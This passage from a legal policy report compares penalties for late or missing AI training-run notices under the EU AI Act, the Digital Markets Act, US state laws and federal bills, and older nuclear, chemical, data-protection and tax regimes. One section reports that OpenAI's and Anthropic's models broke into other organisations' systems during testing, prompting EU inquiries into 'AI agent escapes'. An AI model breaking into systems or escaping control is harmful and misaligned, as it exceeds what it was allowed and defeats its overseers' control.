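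The Digital Markets Act is a closer comparison because it also requires companies to notify when they pass a threshold. It regulates "gatekeepers", the largest online platforms, and companies must tell the Commission when they become large enough to be candidates for that status. The Act caps fines at 10% of worldwide turnover for breaking its main rules of conduct, and at 20% for repeating a similar breach on the same service within eight years. The cap is 1% for failing to notify or to supply the information needed to assess gatekeeper status.

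For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the three sets of rules give these maximum fines:

| Breach | AI Act, Article 101 (general-purpose models) | AI Act, Article 99 (AI systems) | Digital Markets Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to notify on passing a threshold | €300 million | No equivalent in the lowest tier | €100 million |
| Giving the authority a misleading answer | €300 million | €100 million | €100 million |
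| Breaking a substantive rule | €300 million | €300 million, or €700 million for a prohibited use | €1 billion, or €2 billion if repeated |

Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for an AI provider's missing notice as for a substantive violation. Under the Digital Markets Act, a gatekeeper's maximum fine is ten times as large for a substantive violation as for a missing notice. Article 101's maximum is three times the Digital Markets Act's for a missing notice, but less than a third of it for a substantive violation.

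However, neither of the lower tiers separates a late report from a false one. Under the Digital Markets Act, the same 1% ceiling applies to a company that supplies threshold information late, one that supplies misleading information, and one that refuses an inspection. The Act separates reporting violations as a group from substantive ones, and leaves it to the Commission to distinguish a confused company from a dishonest one when setting the fine.

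Under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission can also charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply with certain decisions, starting from a date set in the decision. For the €10 billion company, that is about €1.4 million a day. The Commission can use these daily penalties to enforce a formal request for information, but not to punish a missed notification directly, so it would first have to request the missing information.

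These figures are maximums, and actual fines can be far smaller. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. That is well under 1% of the annual turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, while that law allows fines of up to 10%.

### From suspicion to a fine

The Commission adopted the implementing regulation on 20 July 2026, and it took effect on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers themselves. A case against a provider that had missed its notice would run as follows:

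1. The Commission gathers evidence. It can send information requests, evaluate the model and request measures without opening formal proceedings.
2. It opens proceedings with a view to a possible fine.
3. It sends the provider its preliminary findings, and the provider gets at least 21 days to answer in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives later.
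4. The provider can ask to see the Commission's file, with other companies' business secrets protected.
5. The Commission imposes a fine or closes the case.

The provider can ask for more time to answer if it does so before the deadline and gives good reasons. This applies only to deadlines that the Commission sets, so a provider cannot use it to extend the two-week limit for the original notice, which the Act sets. The implementing regulation gives providers slightly more time by starting time periods under the AI Act on the working day after the event. If a developer finished its compute estimate on a Friday, its two weeks would start on the Monday.

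The Commission may also order interim measures before opening proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It can do so only if there is urgency because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and if there is a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one on first examination.

A late notice for a harmless run would fail the first condition, even if the notice was clearly late. The case is harder when a model looks dangerous but the only breach the Commission can yet show is a missing notice. The regulation does not expressly require the infringement to cause the danger, so the Commission might rely on the missing notice as the infringement and on other evidence for the urgency. A provider would surely argue that the two must be connected, and no court has settled the point. If the Commission's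 reading prevailed, a missing notice would let it hold back a model while it investigated the safety duties, an effect well beyond that of any fine.

The Commission can reopen proceedings if it closed them on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. Suppose a provider says that its model used 9×10^24 FLOP, the Commission closes the case, and training logs later show 1.2×10^25. The Commission can reopen the case without showing that the provider lied, because the provider's motive is not part of the test. It can also reopen a case if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

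### Is a missing notice a continuing violation?

The European Commission has five years to impose a fine, normally counted from the day of the conduct. For "continuing or repeated conduct", the Commission's regulation starts the five years when the conduct ends. The regulation does not define continuing conduct or specify whether failing to notify qualifies.

Suppose a notice is due on 1 October 2026. If missing the deadline is a single event, the Commission has five years to impose a fine, until 1 October 2031. If the violation continues until the developer files, the five years start then, so a developer that files two years late can be fined until 1 October 2033. If the developer never files, the five years may never start. An information request, an invitation to a structured dialogue or the opening of proceedings restarts the period, up to an overall limit of ten years plus any time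 the case spends in court.

The better argument seems to be that the violation continues until the developer notifies the Commission. Article 52 requires notification without delay, and nothing in it suggests that the duty expires after two weeks. Article 101 also requires the Commission to consider how long an infringement lasted. If the infringement happened only at the deadline, its duration would be the same whether the notice came one week or three years late. Treating it as a single event would also let a developer escape a fine for failing to declare a run by hiding it for five years.

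EU merger law offers a precedent for the opposite view. In the Marine Harvest litigation, about a salmon company that took over a rival before notifying the Commission, the EU courts treated the failure to notify as an instantaneous infringement and completing the deal without approval as a continuing one. But a company must notify a merger before completing it, so it can no longer comply afterwards. A developer can still file an overdue Article 52 notice, and the Commission can still use it.

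Even if a missing notification counts as a continuing violation, it may be unclear when the violation ends. Filing a complete notice would presumably end it. Designation might also end it, because the Commission would then have classified the model without the notice. It is less clear whether an incomplete notice would, especially one that omits the calculation showing that the model met the threshold.

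Whether a missed notification is a single event or a continuing violation could also affect notices that providers missed in the first year. The duty to notify has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained its power to fine only on 2 August 2026. If a provider missed a deadline in October 2025 and the violation was a single event, it could argue that the Commission had no power to punish it at the time. If the violation was continuing, the provider was still breaking the rule when the Commission gained that power, and the Commission could at least fine it for the period from then on.

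### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission prefers to start with informal talks. Its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues" a first tool of choice and says the AI Office may use its formal powers if dialogue is not enough. The office held such talks with developers throughout the year before it could fine them.

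Its first formal step was the round of information requests in late August 2026. One set asked developers of advanced models about safety, and another asked companies about training-data summaries. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August and counts more than 30 companies in the training-data set alone. But Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had already reported the requests on 26 August, and the figure of 30 looks like the total for both sets. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) gives the Commission's count as more than 30 companies altogether. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, later put the split at about 10 for safety and about 20 for copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko*.

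The smaller number also fits earlier outside research. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found 39 public summaries in early August and judged that 20 models still lacked one. Outsiders can check for missing summaries because providers have to publish them, but they cannot do the same for notifications, which go to the Commission privately.

A second round of questions followed OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures in July that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* says that the Commission sent each company two requests and received their answers on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both, possibly that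 month or in January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

These cases mainly concern substantive duties, in particular whether the companies assessed and reduced their models' risks. But they have also raised a question that affects late notices, which is whether the Act covers models still in testing. Some lawyers argue that it does not. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing unless the model gets out and affects the EU market. The Commission's guidelines, however, call for a notice within two weeks of the developer's first estimate above the threshold, often before training has started. A provider facing a fine for a late notice about an unreleased model would probably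 quote that official. The Commission could reply that a duty to notify in advance makes no sense if it starts only at release.

None of the reported requests or planned investigations concerns a missing Article 52 notice. Every large developer may have filed on time, or the AI Office may have resolved any lapses in its private talks, but the public record doesn't show which.

The closest guide to how the Commission would treat a missing notice is its handling of missing training-data summaries, which are also overdue documents. According to Mondaq, the companies that received requests about those summaries had also stayed out of the AI Office's informal talks, yet they still received a letter with questions before any fine. A developer that files its notice a month late and responds to the AI Office can probably expect at least as much patience, although Article 101 does not guarantee it.

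## How do American laws and bills grade their penalties?

New York has enacted a separate and much lower daily penalty for a missing filing, which has no equivalent in Article 101 of the AI Act. A bill in the US Congress would create a federal version. In both cases, the filing states who owns the company and whom to contact there, so neither penalty would apply to a developer that failed to report a training run. For about 15 months, the United States had a federal policy of requiring developers to report large training runs, with a very different penalty for failing to do so.

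### Reporting runs under the Defense Production Act

Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that, among other things, lets the president collect information about industries important to national defence. The Commerce Department ran a pilot survey of developers in 2024. That September, its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have required regular reports.

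The proposal would have required a company to tell the bureau each quarter about any training run above 10^26 operations that was under way or planned to start within six months. The company would also have reported any computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second and very fast links between its chips. The bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer.

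The 90-day example run would have met neither condition. Its 9,400 H100 chips have a combined peak of roughly 10^19 operations per second, a tenth of the cluster threshold. A cluster at the threshold would need about 100,000 of these chips. Running at half its peak speed, it would pass 10^26 operations in 23 days. With quarterly reports, a developer could therefore have decided on a very large run just after one filing and finished it before the next was due.

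The Defense Production Act makes it a crime to wilfully withhold information the government requires under it. The Act itself sets a maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both, and the fine does not grow with each day of delay. Because the offence requires wilfulness, a company would have committed a crime by hiding a training run, but not by missing a quarterly report through confusion. Article 101 can apply in both cases because it covers negligence. The American fine was trivial for any firm able to train such a model, but an executive might well have worried about prison.

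President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule, which never took effect. The federal government has since turned to voluntary arrangements. The law firm King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* describes Executive Order 14409, under which companies may submit certain frontier models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before a planned release, but break no rule if they submit late or not at all.

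### California's single cap

The penalty clause of California's SB 53, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, applies to a large frontier developer that does any of the following:

- fails to publish or transmit a "compliant document" that the Act requires
- makes a prohibited false or misleading statement
- fails to report a safety incident
- fails to comply with its own safety framework

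The first three are reporting violations and the last is a substantive one. Each carries a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, and the amount depends on the violation's severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. Like the EU, California therefore leaves it to whoever sets the amount to distinguish between reporting and substantive violations, although California's maximum is far lower for a large company.

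Failure to publish a "compliant document" covers documents that are late, missing or incomplete. The day after a transparency report was due, a developer that has published half of it is in the same position as one that has published nothing. The clause does not require negligence or intent, so an honest mistake about a deadline could in principle lead to a penalty, though a court could treat the mistake as minor.

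SB 53 has no daily penalty. A transparency report that arrives 100 days late probably counts as one violation, with the same $1 million maximum as a report that arrives one day late. The length of the delay can affect the amount only as part of the violation's severity.

The clause also covers only large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller ones must publish a basic transparency report too, but they don't face this penalty if they fail to.

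### New York's two tiers

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's list of breaches almost word for word but raises the maximum penalty for repeat offenders. A first violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and each later one up to $3 million.

The higher maximum applies to repeat violations, whatever the type of breach. A developer that publishes a required document late for the second time faces a maximum of $3 million, while one that ignores its safety framework for the first time faces a maximum of $1 million. The less serious breach therefore has the higher maximum, although the Attorney General would probably ask for less in that case because severity still determines the amount.

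New York adds a lower tier of penalties for the disclosure statement that large frontier developers must file before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. The office that administers the Act can impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day that a developer fails to file the statement or fails to correct false information in it. A developer that has not paid its share of the office's running costs can be charged what it owes.

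The two tiers also have different procedures. The office, part of the Department of Financial Services, can impose the daily penalty itself after notice and a hearing, but the Attorney General has to go to court for the larger penalties. A quick administrative process suits a missing form because the office can check its own records to see whether it arrived.

Developers must renew this filing every two years, and whenever the model changes owners or the information in the statement materially changes. A company that forgets to replace a departed contact person could therefore owe $1,000 a day, even if it hid nothing about its models.

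The start date of the daily penalty is less clear, but the better reading is that the statement is due before day 0. The Act's definition of a frontier developer includes a company that "intends to use" more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and developing a model ordinarily includes the months before it is finished. A developer working at the pace of the example run might argue that it had no frontier model until day 250, because the Act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with that much computing power. That reading would lower the penalty by $250,000.

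### What the FRONTIER Act would add

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the states. It puts its heavier duties on two groups of developers, counting revenue and spending over the previous three years together with their affiliates. "Large" developers have more than $50 million in revenue and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development. "Very large" ones have more than $5 billion in revenue and have spent at least $10 billion. The bill sets these civil penalties:

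| Breach | Penalty |
|---|---|
| No current disclosure statement, false information in one, or a fee not paid on time | $10,000 a day |
| Any breach of section 4, which covers safety frameworks, audits, transparency reports and incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation, with each day a separate violation |
| Most breaches of section 5, which makes very large developers hire licensed independent verifiers | Up to $1 million per violation, with each day a separate violation |
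| Breach of an emergency order | Up to $10 million per violation, with each day a separate violation |

The $10,000 tier covers only one form, and every other reporting violation in section 4 has the same maximum penalty as a breach of the safety framework. A developer that publishes an accurate transparency report 100 days after releasing a model could owe up to $100 million, the same as one that ignored its own safety framework for 100 days. The bill lists no factors, such as severity or intent, to help a court choose an amount below the maximum.

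The lower penalty can turn out harsher because it is fixed at $10,000 a day. If a court finds 100 days of non-compliance, it has no express power to impose less than $1 million, though the Attorney General can decide not to sue. The same court could choose a penalty of $50,000 for a transparency report that is 100 days late.

The bill's rules about development are also more limited than its large penalties suggest. Developers must comply with their own frameworks, which must meet minimum requirements that the Commerce Department would set. A very large developer must also give its verifier access and say how it intends to respond to any recommended fixes. The bill does not expressly penalise the developer for failing to carry out the fixes, although that failure might breach the developer's framework. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary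 of Commerce within 72 hours.

### Statements about owners, not training runs

The federal disclosure statement would require nearly the same information as New York's. In both, a privately held developer has to name every owner with a stake of 5% or more, but no developer has to mention its training runs. A developer could keep an accurate statement on file for years while it trained five models, and the authority would learn of each one only when it was released.

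Large developers have one duty that may reveal unreleased models. New York and the federal bill both require summaries of the catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its models, normally every three months. The summaries need not cover a model that is still in training and not yet in use.

A new duty to declare runs would probably fall under the higher penalty tier, although the drafters could have written the lower one to cover it. New York's office can consider additional reporting requirements by regulation. If it required developers to declare their runs, a missing declaration would most naturally count as a document that the Act requires them to transmit, with a penalty of up to $1 million or $3 million. The $1,000 tier covers only the disclosure statement and the office's costs. If Congress amended section 4 of the FRONTIER Act to require declarations of runs and left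 the penalties alone, a late declaration could cost up to $1 million a day.

### False information in the lower tier

Both lower tiers treat false information in the same way as a missing statement. Consider three developers under the FRONTIER Act, each of which is in breach for 100 days:

- The first files an accurate statement 100 days late because its legal team overlooked the deadline.
- The second files on time but, through a clerical error, leaves out an investor with a 6% stake.
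- The third files on time and deliberately names a false owner to hide a foreign backer.

Each developer owes $1 million. The third has concealed something, and the authority is unlikely to look for it because a complete statement is on file. This penalty therefore gives a developer with something to hide a reason to file a false statement on time rather than a true one late.

Federal criminal law makes up for some of this. Anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement to a federal agency can go to prison for up to five years. That would apply only to the third developer. But prosecutors would have to prove what the company's managers knew, and the bill has no intermediate penalty for carelessness.

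The FRONTIER Act treats innocent mistakes more strictly in disclosure statements than in transparency reports, where accuracy matters more. A false statement in a transparency report, such as one about catastrophic risk, is a breach only if the developer made it "knowingly", and the bill excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Neither condition applies to the disclosure statement, so an innocent mistake about a shareholder leads to a fixed daily penalty.

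New York's text is somewhat better on this point, because it penalizes falsehood for each day the developer "fails to correct false information", which gives a developer a reason to fix an error as soon as it notices one. The Act does not specify whether the days count from the original filing or from when the developer learned of the mistake. The 6% investor would owe $100,000 if they count from the filing, but might owe nothing if they count from discovery.

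### Do the tiers overlap?

The FRONTIER Act's $1 million clause covers a developer that "violates this section", meaning all of section 4, which includes the disclosure statement requirement. Read literally, the clause could make a developer without a statement liable for up to $1 million a day, and the lower tier would not shield any developer from the higher penalty.

A developer would have two good replies. First, courts generally prefer a specific provision to a general one, and the $10,000 clause deals specifically with disclosure statements. Second, courts try to avoid readings that leave a clause with no purpose, and few prosecutors would seek $10,000 a day if they could seek $1 million.

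The government could point to section 5, where the penalty clause lists by letter the subsections it applies to. The drafters knew how to limit a penalty to part of a section but did not do so in section 4. The government could also argue that the smaller penalty still has a purpose as a guaranteed minimum, with the larger one available for bad cases. On that reading, the penalty for a statement that is 100 days late would be between $1 million and $101 million.

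The developer probably has the stronger argument, but it could still lose. A four-word amendment excluding the disclosure subsection from the larger penalty would settle the question.

New York has a similar problem. Its $1 million penalty covers failure to transmit a compliant document required "under this article", and a disclosure statement looks like such a document. The Act also adds the $1,000 daily penalty to any other penalty, so the argument that the specific clause replaces the general one is weaker there than in Congress. A developer could reply that the Act requires it to "file" the statement and uses "transmit" for other documents. The answer matters because the daily penalty would take 1,000 days to reach the $1 million maximum for a first violation.

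The overlap could expose a developer to an injunction as well as a financial penalty. The FRONTIER Act lets the Attorney General seek an injunction to enforce any part of section 4, which forbids a large developer to develop a frontier model without a current statement. In theory, a court could order a company to stop training because its statement was missing, though in practice the company would quickly file it. Unlike the licensing scheme in *Certified Safe*, the Act only requires the developer to file, and the authority has no stated power to refuse the statement.

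### Emergency orders for imminent danger

The FRONTIER Act separates dangerous development from reporting most clearly in its emergency orders. With these orders, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It must involve a weapon, an autonomous cyberattack or serious crime, or a model that evades control.

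The Secretary can issue an order without showing that the developer broke any rule, so a company that has filed every report properly could still receive one. Failure to file would not be sufficient grounds for an order. The EU's interim measures, by contrast, also require preliminary evidence of an infringement.

An order would normally follow these steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the risk is imminent. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close for that.
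2. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days.
3. The developer has 10 days to ask for an expedited hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
4. The Secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days, and can renew it by making a new finding each time.

If the developer asks for a hearing on day 10 and the Secretary takes the full 30 days, the decision comes on day 40. That leaves five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. Before a final order, courts can hear only constitutional challenges. Afterward, the federal district court in Washington can review the final order.

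A developer that disobeys an order to stop faces a penalty of up to $10 million a day. A person who wilfully violates the order, or directs someone else to, also faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. These are the only criminal penalties in the bill.

The bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials to halt a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not lawfully use an injunction over a missing disclosure statement in place of an emergency order, so they would have to prove the danger.

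### Where the federal bills stand

The FRONTIER Act was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought Congress might combine the bill with related ones for a floor vote in December.

The FRONTIER Act would also change the state penalties if it passed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that an earlier draft closely tracked the laws in California and New York and a similar bill in Illinois. The act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of all three states. New York's disclosure statement does not clearly fall under any of those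 subjects, although the bill mentions some registration requirements. The state might conceivably keep its $1,000 daily penalty and lose the larger ones.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a narrower bill, S.5061, on 21 July 2026, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th) Legislative Design*. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), would require a provider to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. It has no compute threshold and covers models that perform well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health.

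A provider that breaks the access rule would be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model is on the market without the agency's security guidance. The bill sets no maximum. It also creates a registry of frontier models but states no fine for failing to register.

S.5061 gives providers a right to cure, which the California and New York penalties and the FRONTIER Act's daily penalties lack. Before suing, the Attorney General must notify the provider and allow it seven days to withdraw the model and give the agency access. A provider that does both in that time could apparently avoid the fine, even if the model had already been on sale for 100 days. Without this right, a provider would struggle to stop the fine, because it runs until the provider has guidance that only the agency can issue. King & Spalding calls the result a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime, since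 providers could ignore the guidance once they had it.

Warner joined Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey in another attempt in September. *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026) describes a bill that would create an AI safety board under the Commerce Department and require developers to share new models with the government before release. It is probably the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* attributes to the same three senators. According to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026), they tried to force a vote, but a Republican objection blocked it. The bill's penalties are unclear from press accounts. Developers would have to share a model only if they planned to release it, so this bill too would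 let a training run go undeclared.

Legisletter's *S. 2938* summarises an older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, under which the Department of Energy would test systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The penalty for non-compliance would be at least $1 million a day.

Any of these bills would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new AI rules, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), which covers separate Senate negotiations.

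### A delay of 100 days

The amounts are easiest to compare over the same period, although the breaches differ:

| Law or bill | Status | What is 100 days late | Possible penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | A required document | Up to $1 million, if it counts as one violation |
| RAISE Act, lower tier | Enacted, effective January 2027 | The disclosure statement | $100,000 |
| RAISE Act, higher tier | Enacted, effective January 2027 | A required document | Up to $1 million, or $3 million after an earlier violation |
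| FRONTIER Act, lower tier | Bill | The disclosure statement | $1 million |
| FRONTIER Act, higher tier | Bill | A transparency or incident report | Up to $100 million |
| S.5061 | Bill | Access for the National Security Agency, with the model already on sale | At least $10 million, unless the provider cures the breach |

The penalty for a disclosure statement violation would be ten times as high at the federal level as in New York. The maximum penalty in the FRONTIER Act's higher tier is 100 times the fixed amount in its lower tier, though the documents involved may be equally late and equally accurate. A developer three months past a deadline might hesitate to come forward if it did not know which tier would apply.

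None of the penalties in the table applies to an undeclared training run. The €10 billion company that risks a €300 million fine for a missing notice in the EU could train a model with 10^26 operations in California and tell no American authority until release, without owing a penalty.

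## How do older reporting regimes treat late filings?

No authority is known to have fined a developer for reporting a training run late, so the practical evidence comes from fields where regulators have dealt with late reports for decades. The five regimes compared here cover nuclear material, chemical releases, personal data, tax and energy statistics. All five are in force, but they are only analogies for AI. The analogy is weakest on assessing danger, because a nuclear or chemical regulator can usually find out how dangerous the unreported matter was before it sets a penalty, and an AI authority may not be able to.

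### Nuclear material: what would the regulator have done?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees power reactors, as well as hospitals and small firms that use radioactive sources. It assigns most reporting violations one of four severity levels, with level I the most serious. When a licensee fails to make a required report, the level depends on the significance of the matter it should have reported, according to the NRC's enforcement policy (2025). The NRC may choose a lower level if the licensee reported late rather than not at all.

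A violation's severity level determines the starting point for a fine. The August 2025 policy uses a base of $360,000 for a power reactor and $18,000 for a hospital or university. Fines start at 100% of the base for level I, 80% for level II and 50% for level III. Level IV normally brings no fine. The legal maximum is $372,240 per violation per day, according to the NRC's *Adjustment of Civil Penalties for Inflation for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026).

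A revised NRC enforcement policy took effect on 27 February 2026 (NRC, 2026). Wright, as the agency's chairman, had approved a draft the previous September in *Proposed Revisions to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Enforcement Policy*. The draft keeps the rule about late reports and gives examples of reporting failures at each level. Most of the examples depend on what the NRC would probably have done if it had received the report.

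| What the NRC would probably have done | Ordinary failure to report | Deliberate failure, or careless disregard of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the work to stop, or taken other immediate action | Level II | Level I |
| Reconsidered a decision, or opened a substantial further inquiry | Level III | Level II |
| Widened the next routine inspection | Level IV | Typically at least level III |

The NRC usually treats a deliberate failure as one severity level higher. If a reactor fails to file a report that would have led to an order to stop, the base fine is $288,000, or $360,000 if the failure was deliberate. A hospital's late report of a treatment error is a less serious, level IV violation if the delay did not affect the NRC's response.

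The NRC normally won't cite a licensee for failing to report an event it didn't know about, but it normally will if the licensee knew about the event and didn't realise it had to report it. Under the same rule, an AI developer would escape citation if faulty logs omitted part of its compute, but not if its lawyers misread the threshold. The rule could also reward a developer for never measuring its compute, unless the authority treated that as careless disregard. The EU's negligence standard deals with this case more directly.

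The NRC's Form 241 is a fairly close parallel to a notice about a training run. Many American states license users of radioactive material themselves, and a firm with a state licence must file the form at least three days before it works in an area under the NRC's jurisdiction. Wright's draft places a failure to file at level III, or at level IV for a small, isolated job that would not have prompted an inspection. The NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Materials Licensees* records two recent cases. A & M Engineering received a level III notice of violation but no fine in 2023. Advanced Inspection Technologies faced a proposed fine of $8,000 in 2022, and the NRC also cited it for failing to provide complete and accurate information. The parallel is imperfect because a firm that skips the form is also working without the NRC's authorisation, which makes the violation partly substantive,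 as it would be under the licensing scheme in *Certified Safe*.

The NRC's action against a veterans' hospital in Philadelphia shows how it divides a fine when a licensee breaks both safety and reporting rules. According to the NRC, doctors placed radioactive seeds incorrectly in 97 of the 116 prostate cancer treatments the hospital carried out between 2002 and 2008, and the hospital failed to report these errors. In March 2010 the agency proposed a fine of $227,500 for eight violations. Fierce Healthcare's *NRC Proposes $227,500 Fine Against Department of Veterans Affairs* reports that $208,000 was for the lack of proper treatment procedures. The other $19,500, less than 9% of the total, was for a group of lesser violations that included the failure to report errors by the next day.

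The delay also put some of the hospital's treatment errors beyond punishment. When the Department of Veterans Affairs began reporting the errors in May 2008, the time limit for penalties had already expired for several of them, and it expired for more during the review. The department eventually agreed to waive the limit for a year, but this helped only with errors whose limit had not yet expired.

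### Chemical releases: how late, and how much?

The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA), a 1986 US law, requires a facility to alert state and local emergency planners immediately when it releases more than a set quantity of a hazardous chemical. Delay is punished because late notice could seriously hamper the response and threaten people's health, according to *EPCRA Enforcement Programs and Priorities*.

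The Environmental Protection Agency's *Enforcement Response Policy* (1999) sets penalties using a grid of lateness and quantity released. A notice falls in the top band for lateness if it comes more than two hours after the facility learned of the release, and shorter delays fall in two lower bands. The three quantity bands cover releases of up to five times the reportable amount, five to ten times, and more than ten times. The penalty for a large release that the facility never reported therefore starts near the legal maximum, now $71,545 per violation, while the penalty for a small release reported 40 minutes late starts far below it.

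The EPA bases the starting penalty on lateness and quantity. It then adjusts that amount for the facility's culpability (including intent), its history of violations, the money it saved by not complying, and whether it disclosed the violation voluntarily.

A facility that fails to report a release on time cannot defend itself by showing that the release was harmless. In 1992, the EPA's Environmental Appeals Board held that Genicom Corporation had to notify the authorities once it learned of a reportable release, even without proof of any risk outside the site (*In the Matter of Genicom Corporation*). The board treated two releases as two violations and upheld a penalty of $74,812.50. Under the same reasoning, an AI developer that failed to declare two runs could expect each missing notice to count as a separate violation, even if both models had turned out to be safe.

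EPCRA also requires annual reports on toxic chemicals, for which a delay is less urgent. The penalty for a late report rises daily over the first year, after which the EPA treats the report as if the company had never filed it. EPA's *Enforcement Response Policy for Section 313* lists responses ranging from no action and a notice of noncompliance to civil penalties and prosecution under the federal law on false statements. EPA EAB's *In re Steeltech, Limited* (1999) concerned nine violations of this annual duty, for which a judge had set a total penalty of $61,736 under that policy, or about $6,900 per violation.

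### Personal data: two fines for lateness

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company must notify its regulator of a data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The maximum fine for missing the deadline is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is twice as high for breaking the regulation's basic principles for handling data.

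Twitter's case began with a bug that exposed some users' protected posts. A contractor found it on 26 December 2018, and Twitter told the Irish regulator on 8 January 2019, according to Research Live's *Twitter issued with GDPR fine from Irish regulator*. The Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry Concerning Twitter International Company (‘TIC’)* reports that the bug had existed since November 2014 and affected 88,726 users in the EU and neighbouring countries. The inquiry examined only whether Twitter had notified and documented the breach properly, not whether it should have prevented it.

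Much of the dispute was about when Twitter learned of the breach. Its Irish subsidiary, which was responsible under EU law, said it found out only on 7 January because staff at the American parent had failed to alert its data protection officer. The Data Protection Commission's decision, *In the matter of Twitter International Company* (2020), found that the subsidiary should have known by 3 January, so the notice was due on 6 January and was about two days late. The same dispute could easily arise over a training run, since the engineers who forecast the compute may work for a different company in the group, on a different continent, from the people who file notices in Brussels.

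Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Twitter €450,000 for the late notice and the poor documentation together. Arthur Cox's *Data Protection Commission Imposes a fine on Twitter* (2020) describes how the regulator first proposed between $150,000 and $300,000, and how the European Data Protection Board, which settles disputes between national regulators, made it raise the amount. The fine was still less than 1% of the maximum of about $60 million. Inside Privacy's *Twitter Fine* reports that the case, which concerned a two-day delay, took almost two years and produced a decision of nearly 200 pages.

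In 2021, the Dutch regulator announced a €475,000 fine on Booking.com solely for reporting a data breach late. Criminals had tricked hotel staff into giving up their login details and obtained the data of more than 4,000 customers. Booking.com learned of the breach on 13 January 2019 and reported it on 7 February, 22 days after the deadline.

Booking.com's and Twitter's fines are nearly equal, although Booking.com's delay was about eleven times as long. Booking.com's fine works out at about €21,600 per day late and Twitter's at about €225,000, though part of Twitter's fine was for poor documentation. The European regulators clearly did not apply a daily rate. They considered the circumstances as a whole, much as the European Commission must under Article 101 of the AI Act, so neither case would help a developer much in predicting the fine for a month's delay.

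Two further GDPR rules help honest companies. A company that misses the 72-hour deadline must explain the delay when it files, and one that doesn't yet have all the facts can supply them in stages.

### Tax: a monthly charge with a cap

American tax law has the most mechanical rule of the five regimes. A person who files an income tax return late owes a penalty of 5% of the unpaid tax for each month or part of a month the return is late, up to 25%. If the failure to file was fraudulent, the rate is 15% a month, up to 75%.

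Take a taxpayer who owes $100,000, leaving aside interest and the separate charge for paying late:

| How late the return is | Ordinary lateness | Fraudulent failure to file |
|---|---|---|
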